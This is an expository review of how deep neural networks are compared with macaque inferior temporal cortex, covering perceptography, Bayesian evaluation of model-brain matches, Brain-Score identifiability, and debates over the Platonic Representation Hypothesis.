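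*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* uses a method called perceptography to produce pictures of what a monkey sees during stimulation, which detection alone doesn't reveal. The monkey learns to report stimulation, and an algorithm searches for brief distortions of the image on the screen that the monkey finds hard to distinguish from being stimulated. The resulting picture, called a perceptogram, is an estimate of how stimulation changes the monkey's view of the original image. The method resembles an evolutionary search, except that the monkey's reports guide it instead of a firing rate.

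In *Perceptography of face neurons* (2026), Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues applied the method using electrodes that could also record from the neurons. When they stimulated a face patch, faces appeared in the perceptograms whether the original image showed a face or another object. Stimulating IT outside the face patch did not turn objects into faces. The faces appeared only on the side of the image opposite the stimulated hemisphere, where the face neurons also responded more strongly to faces. In this case, what the neurons respond to agrees with what their activity adds to perception.

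Researchers could run the same test on a network by activating its face units while it processes a picture of an object. They would then search for the distortion of the picture that changes the network's later layers in the most similar way, and compare that distortion with the monkey's perceptogram. Agreement would show that the face units and the face patch have similar effects on later processing. It would not establish a match for any single neuron, because the stimulation affects many neighbouring neurons at once. In the original light-based experiments, it affected about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which contains tens of thousands of neurons.

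## What a match is evidence for

A match between a network and visual cortex supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the match would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. If almost any network would get a high prediction score, even a score close to 1 is weak evidence for one network in particular.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a network layer and IT get from an image to a response by the same steps, and let *E* be an experimental result. Then

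$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}$$

The left side is the odds on *H* after the result, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the result is if *H* is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### An example with invented numbers

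Suppose someone starts with even odds on *H* and thinks a high prediction score on new photographs has a probability of 0.9 if *H* is true and 0.8 if it is false. Observing a high score changes the odds to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1, and raises the probability of *H* from 50% to 53%.

The researchers then use the model to try to set the neurons' firing rates, as in parametric control, and the rates change as intended. Suppose that, given the earlier score, this success has a probability of 0.8 if *H* is true and 0.2 if it is false. The success then multiplies the odds of *H* by four, to 4.5 to 1, and raises its probability to 82%.

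With the same numbers, a low prediction score would have lowered the probability of *H* from 50% to 33%, because a low score is half as likely if *H* is true (0.1) as if it is false (0.2). Passing an easy test therefore changes the odds much less than failing it does.

The phrase "given the earlier score" matters too. If successes on ten similar sets of photographs counted as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, together they would raise the probability of *H* to 76%. But a network that predicts responses to one set for the wrong reason will probably do so for the other nine, so the later successes add almost no evidence for *H*.

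The rise to 82% depends mostly on the 0.2, which nobody has measured. In a face patch, a model might control neurons fairly well just by ignoring faint patterns and making pictures more face-like. Someone who found that plausible might use 0.5 instead, which would give 64%.

### Other ways to get a match

"Not *H*" covers several explanations. To get the probability of a match without shared steps, we average the probability of a match under each one, weighted by how plausible that explanation is. The table lists the main explanations for a match, starting with *H*.

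| Explanation of a match | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Shared computation | The agreement extends to unusual images, intermediate steps and timing |
| Shared visual world | Models that never receive the image also predict the neurons |
| Shared task | Networks trained on that task match better than the same networks trained on others |
| Flexible fitting | Untrained networks, or any layer with enough dimensions, score nearly as well |
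| Choice of images | The match weakens when the images change |

A shared world, a shared task and a shared way of computing can together explain a match. Two systems that see the same world and solve the same problem might compute in the same way as a result. The alternative to *H*, the hypothesis that they compute in the same way, is that the world and the task led them to similar responses by different steps.

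There is some evidence for each of the last four. Language models predicted responses in macaque IT from captions, which points to the shared visual world. Yamins and colleagues found that choosing networks for their accuracy at recognising objects also improved predictions of IT, which points to the task. However, Conwell and colleagues later found that networks with quite different training objectives scored about equally well.

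Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, cite two findings consistent with the idea that a match can result from flexible fitting. The first is that untrained networks often predict brain responses fairly well. The second, from Elmoznino and Bonner (2022), is that layers whose activations vary along more dimensions predict macaque IT better, even after allowing for the number of units, the depth of the layer and the type of training. A weighted sum can fit more patterns of response when it has more dimensions to combine. But those dimensions could also be features that IT uses, so the second finding doesn't show that the fit is spurious.

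The network that ranks highest can depend on the choice of images or recordings. When Bowers and colleagues checked Brain-Score, it had two V1 tests, and networks' scores on the two correlated at only 0.42. One small network scored 0.783 on the first test, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the second, outside the top 110. In evolutionary searches, the generator's bias can also make units and neurons appear to agree.

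### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Nobody knows the brain's true architecture, so it is hard to tell how often a wrong model scores well. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) replaced the brain with artificial networks whose architecture was known, and tested whether the usual scores identified the right architecture.

On Brain-Score, which compares networks with real neural recordings, networks built from very different operations had nearly the same scores, with a standard deviation of 0.016 for IT and 0.023 for V4. Either the networks were equally good models, or the scores didn't distinguish better models from worse ones.

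Han and colleagues used six architectures for the simulation. Three were ordinary convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), and one, CORnet-S, had recurrent connections. The other two were a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines information across image patches without convolution or attention. Each network in turn stood in for the brain. They recorded the activity of 3,000 units from each of its layers as it processed 3,200 of the rendered-object pictures that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT, then used ridge regression to predict that activity from every candidate network. The candidate with the same architecture as the stand-in had started its training from different random weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the candidate was an exact copy.

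For most layers, the target network's own architecture had the highest median score. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored higher. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, so a researcher relying on these scores would have concluded that a purely feedforward system had recurrent connections.

Researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion about real brains. Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ventral stream relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons' responses better. Nonaka and colleagues found in 2021 that plain feedforward networks matched the brain better than networks with branches or skip connections, and took this as a sign that feedforward connections are important. Both conclusions could be correct, but the simulation suggests that scores alone are poor evidence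 for either.

Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two populations without fitting any weights. If *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two populations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some wrong ones came close. With all the target's units instead of 3,000 per layer, the right architecture won by a wider margin.

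To compare sets of images, they measured how far the right architecture stood out from the average of the wrong ones:

$$\text{identifiability}=\frac{s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}}+\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the right network scores 0.8 and the others average 0.7, for example, the index is only 0.07. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for the texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, even for early layers. Han and colleagues therefore recommend more natural images. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

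A researcher may care less about the exact network than about a general principle, such as whether the brain uses convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as models of three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The two groups' average scores differed reliably in 44 of the targets' 54 layers with regression, and in 39 with CKA. But in almost every layer, the scores of individual networks from the two groups overlapped. Testing a dozen networks of each type is therefore more informative than testing one of each, which could easily give the wrong answer.

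These results came from much better conditions than neuroscientists have. The networks had no noise, and in the first test the right answer was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues estimate that sampling the same share of a layer as electrodes record of visual cortex would mean using between 1 and 200 units, rather than 3,000.

AlexNet also predicted the real macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Its score on the other AlexNet shows that even a model with the right architecture can fall well short of a perfect regression score, so the gap between a network's score and the noise ceiling is a poor measure of how wrong the network is. The similar score on the macaque recordings doesn't show that the brain is an AlexNet. If several networks have already reached the level that a correct one would reach, higher scores won't identify the correct one.

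Other evidence can still rule out a model that scores well. Chang and colleagues (2021) found that a model from computer graphics predicted face responses in IT better than every other model they compared. But that model requires operations, such as finding corresponding points on different faces, that neurons have no obvious way to implement. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers need to check architecture separately, through anatomy and physiology, or design images to which different architectures must respond differently. For instance, a network with only local connections should show less interaction between distant parts of an image than one in which every unit connects to every other.

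### Prediction and controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues object more broadly that most claims of similarity between networks and primate vision rest on prediction-based experiments, which score a model on a varied set of images. They argue that these experiments can't show which features produced the good predictions. They use an example from Guest and Martin: a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have entirely different mechanisms. They contrast prediction-based experiments with controlled ones, in which the researcher changes one property of the image to test a hypothesis about it.

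The main evidence from Dujmović and colleagues (2022) comes from networks that rely on shortcuts in the images. In earlier work, members of the group had added a pixel to each training photograph in a position that indicated the category, and networks learned to use the pixel instead of the object. For the 2022 paper, they added small patches of pixels, whose positions also indicated the category, to the pictures from Majaj and colleagues' recordings, and trained a network that came to rely on the patches. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches.

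The researchers used representational similarity analysis to check whether the same pairs of images evoked similar responses in the network and in IT. When the patches were close together for categories that evoked similar IT responses, the cheating network was about as similar to IT as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. The similarity was lower with other arrangements of the patches.

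In work still unpublished in 2023, the group found that regression scores also rose sharply when the pictures contained the patches, wherever the patches were. A likely reason is that the patches reveal the category, and category alone explained 15% of the variance in IT in the 2014 study.

These results show that a network can match IT while using a feature the monkeys never saw, but not how often this happens, because the researchers placed the patches with the IT responses in mind. Features do occur together in ordinary photographs, however. A cat's outline nearly always appears with fur, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a neuron that responds to shape.

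Bowers and colleagues therefore ask for severe tests, meaning experiments that a model would probably fail if it were wrong. In Bayes' rule, a severe test has a small *P*(*E* | not *H*).

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) replied that the critics attack the leading models without offering better ones. They argued that a model of vision has to accept any image as input, and that a public set of tests is the best way to compare such models. They objected that theories built around one illusion or one kind of simple shape apply to almost none of the images a person might see. They also said that Brain-Score can include controlled experiments.

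Golan and colleagues, in a commentary published alongside Bowers and colleagues' article, argue that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network can't refute them all. Researchers have often used such failures to build better networks. Golan and colleagues also point out that researchers can severely test models that accept any image by using them to generate metamers, controversial stimuli and images predicted to drive a neuron unusually hard.

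In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny wanting to abandon networks and describe a set of controlled tests they are building for them. They complain that DiCarlo and colleagues never address the problem of linked features. They also note that controlled experiments revealed both of the failures that Golan and colleagues cite as having led to progress, which are reliance on texture and sensitivity to tiny image changes.

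Love and Mok, two other commentators in the exchange, cited a more direct test of correspondence, in which researchers replaced the activations of a network layer with recorded brain activity, converted by fitted weights. The network still recognised objects better than chance, but Bowers and colleagues report that its accuracy dropped from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in another. They add that the converted activity could work through linked features, as a regression can. Accuracy above chance is therefore likely even if the brain and the network represent objects rather differently.

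Love and Mok recommend asking which model is most probable given the data, instead of trying to falsify models that everyone knows are incomplete. Bowers and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which data are included. If researchers included the main findings of perceptual psychology, they say, the most probable model would often be one that can't process photographs.

The two sides disagree less about macaque neurons than they seem to. In parametric control, researchers deliberately change an image and check whether the change has the predicted effect. This is a controlled experiment, and it requires a model that accepts images. Bowers and colleagues' objection applies fully to a prediction score and much less to a successful control experiment. It still applies in part because the search changes whatever the network relies on, which may be several linked properties at once. Researchers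 have to vary a face's outline and texture separately to find out which one the neuron responds to.

### Explaining without matching part for part

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) argues that it is too strict to require every unit in a network to correspond to a neuron with the same inputs. By that standard, no current network would explain anything about visual cortex.

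In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a rule known as model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. Under this rule, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A formula that predicts the tides without mentioning gravity would not meet this condition. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a difficulty with the rule, which seems to require a fairly direct correspondence between components and so may exclude much of computational neuroscience.

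Cao and Yamins propose a version of the rule, 3M++, that allows more abstraction and adds two conditions. The model must be runnable, which means it contains enough of the causal structure to produce the phenomenon itself. Researchers must also map the model to a brain with the same kind of transformation they would use to map one animal's brain to another's.

Cao and Yamins argue that experimenters already work at the level of abstraction used in network models. Someone who counts a neuron's spikes has chosen to ignore its ion channels and shape. The standard description of a neuron at this level, a weighted sum of inputs followed by a simple nonlinear rule, also describes a unit in a convolutional network. They call this description provisional and say that a better description of single neurons could replace it without changing the rest of their argument.

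The two conditions handle some awkward cases well. A language model that predicts IT responses from captions can't turn a picture into a response, because a person has already looked at the picture and described it, so the model isn't a runnable model of the ventral stream. The digital clock tells the time, but its circuits don't correspond to the other clock's gears the way the parts of two mechanical clocks correspond to each other.

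Han and colleagues' results are harder to accommodate. If very different architectures map to the same recordings almost equally well, the mapping can't show which of them has the brain's mechanism. A defender could reply that the architectures share an abstract mechanism, a series of stages that gradually make objects easier to recognise, and differ only in lower-level details such as convolution or recurrence. The match would then be decent evidence for the abstract claim, but that claim leaves open most of what a physiologist wants to know, including whether feedback matters.

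Cao and Yamins concluded in 2021 that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of this abstract kind. Their second condition has since become harder to meet. Recordings from two monkeys predict each other about equally well, but many network units cannot be predicted by a weighted sum of responses in IT, so these networks are only a partial match by the standard of mapping between animals.

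A model can meet both conditions and still be hard to understand. Cao and Yamins say that an explanation must be intelligible as well as mechanistic, but leave intelligibility to a companion paper. Cowley and colleagues' compact V4 models are one attempt to make models easier to understand.

### Universality and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Two hypotheses would make it unsurprising for artificial networks to resemble brains. The first is universality, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020). It holds that different networks trained on different tasks form similar features and similar circuits for computing them. If this extended to the brain, researchers should find individual neurons and connections that match those in artificial networks.

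In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare the distances between a network's representations instead of its individual units. They argue that as networks improve, they increasingly represent the same pictures or sentences as similar, even when one network learned from images and the other from text. They suggest that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Two networks could match perfectly in these distances without having any units in common, because rotating a layer changes its units but not the distances.

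The evidence supports a limited form of universality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites a series of studies in which networks that started from different random weights often developed functionally similar features. But most of the dimensions that Chen and Bonner examined were specific to one network, and even the most universal dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' study agreed only moderately across networks. These results are about features. The claim that circuits are also similar needs separate evidence, and macaque studies provide little of it because researchers have not yet traced the connections that produce a V4 or IT neuron's preferences.

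Researchers could test universality in the brain directly by finding a feature that several networks share but nobody has looked for in visual cortex, and then searching for it in neurons there.

### Similarity that grows with size

Researchers disagree about whether the convergence in distances is real, partly because some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. CKA is an example. Suppose two layers each have *p* units that produce independent random numbers for *n* images. Their CKA is then approximately

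$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 1,000 images, the similarity between networks that have learned nothing is 0.09 for layers of 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. A researcher who compared larger and larger networks of this kind would see similarity rise steadily.

One can estimate this chance level by shuffling the images for one network, so that its response to a dog is paired with the other network's response to a chair, and recomputing the score. Gröger and colleagues (2026) used this method to correct similarity scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), CKA and two related measures largely stopped rising with network size after the correction, but measures based on nearest neighbours kept rising.

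A nearest-neighbour measure finds the *k* images most similar to each image in each of two networks, then calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 images, whatever the size of the networks. That makes the rise in these measures harder to dismiss as chance. But agreement about neighbours is weak evidence of similarity because it ignores distances. If a cat is at distance 1 from a dog and 2 from a car in one network, and at distances 1 and 50 in another, the dog is the cat's nearest neighbour in both. Gröger and colleagues found that networks increasingly agreed on which images were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. They proposed that only these local relations converge, and named this view after Aristotle.

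Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair, and larger networks offer more pairs to choose from. Shi, Han and colleagues show that correcting the best pair's score can itself remove the growth in CKA, and they conclude that convergence in the full set of distances is still an open question. In their analysis, Huh and colleagues used evidence of one of the weakest kinds of agreement to claim one of the strongest.

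*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but accepts that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. It suggests a more modest hypothesis, that different networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. This version fits the neighbour results better, since shared training data may account for some of the agreement.

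### Do networks converge with the brain?

Almost all of this evidence compares networks with other networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same ideal representation, larger models should match brain activity better, and so should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data. For macaque visual cortex, the first prediction has held only up to a point. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the match levels off, and Linsley and colleagues reported that it declines among the most accurate networks.

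If all capable networks converge on similar representations, any of them is likely to match IT well. A good match would then be evidence that the visual world strongly constrains any system that learns to see, but very weak evidence for the tested network's architecture or training method.

Mineault argues that if the hypothesis were exactly true of the brain, neuroscientists could just wait for AI models to improve. Since the match has stalled well short of exact, Mineault thinks researchers should expect agreement by default and mainly study the differences.

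One of Mineault's examples is how quickly the variance of a population's responses falls from its largest dimension to its smallest. Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that in mouse V1 the variance of the *i*th dimension is roughly proportional to 1/*i*, and later work found much the same in macaque V1. They argued that a slower decline would stop the responses from changing smoothly with the image, and that a faster one would reduce how much the neurons could represent. Mineault argues that networks balance smoothness and capacity differently, which could help explain why they are less robust than brains.

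Several teams, including groups at Meta and Stanford, have released or begun building large models trained directly on recordings from human or mouse brains, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Mineault argued for this approach in a debate with Bing Wen Brunton, published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes two points at issue: whether a model that predicts brain activity well also helps explain it, and whether a good explanation must include the body.

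A match is weak evidence that a model works as neurons do if the model was trained on recordings from them. Its training rewards it for predicting neurons, so it should predict them whether or not it works the same way, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yamins and colleagues' 2014 result was surprising partly because their network predicted IT responses although nobody had fitted its features to neurons. A model trained on recordings can still help explain the neurons if researchers analyze how its parts work, as Cowley and colleagues did, or use it to design experiments that could prove its predictions wrong.

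*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works and that models should reflect this. The macaque experiments can't do much to test that view, because the monkeys keep their eyes on a dot while pictures appear for about a tenth of a second. Under these conditions, a network without a body might predict the neurons well even if the body is essential to ordinary vision. A useful experiment would record from the same neurons while the monkey looked around and reached for things, then compare the predictions of a network that only receives images with those of one that also controls where it looks.
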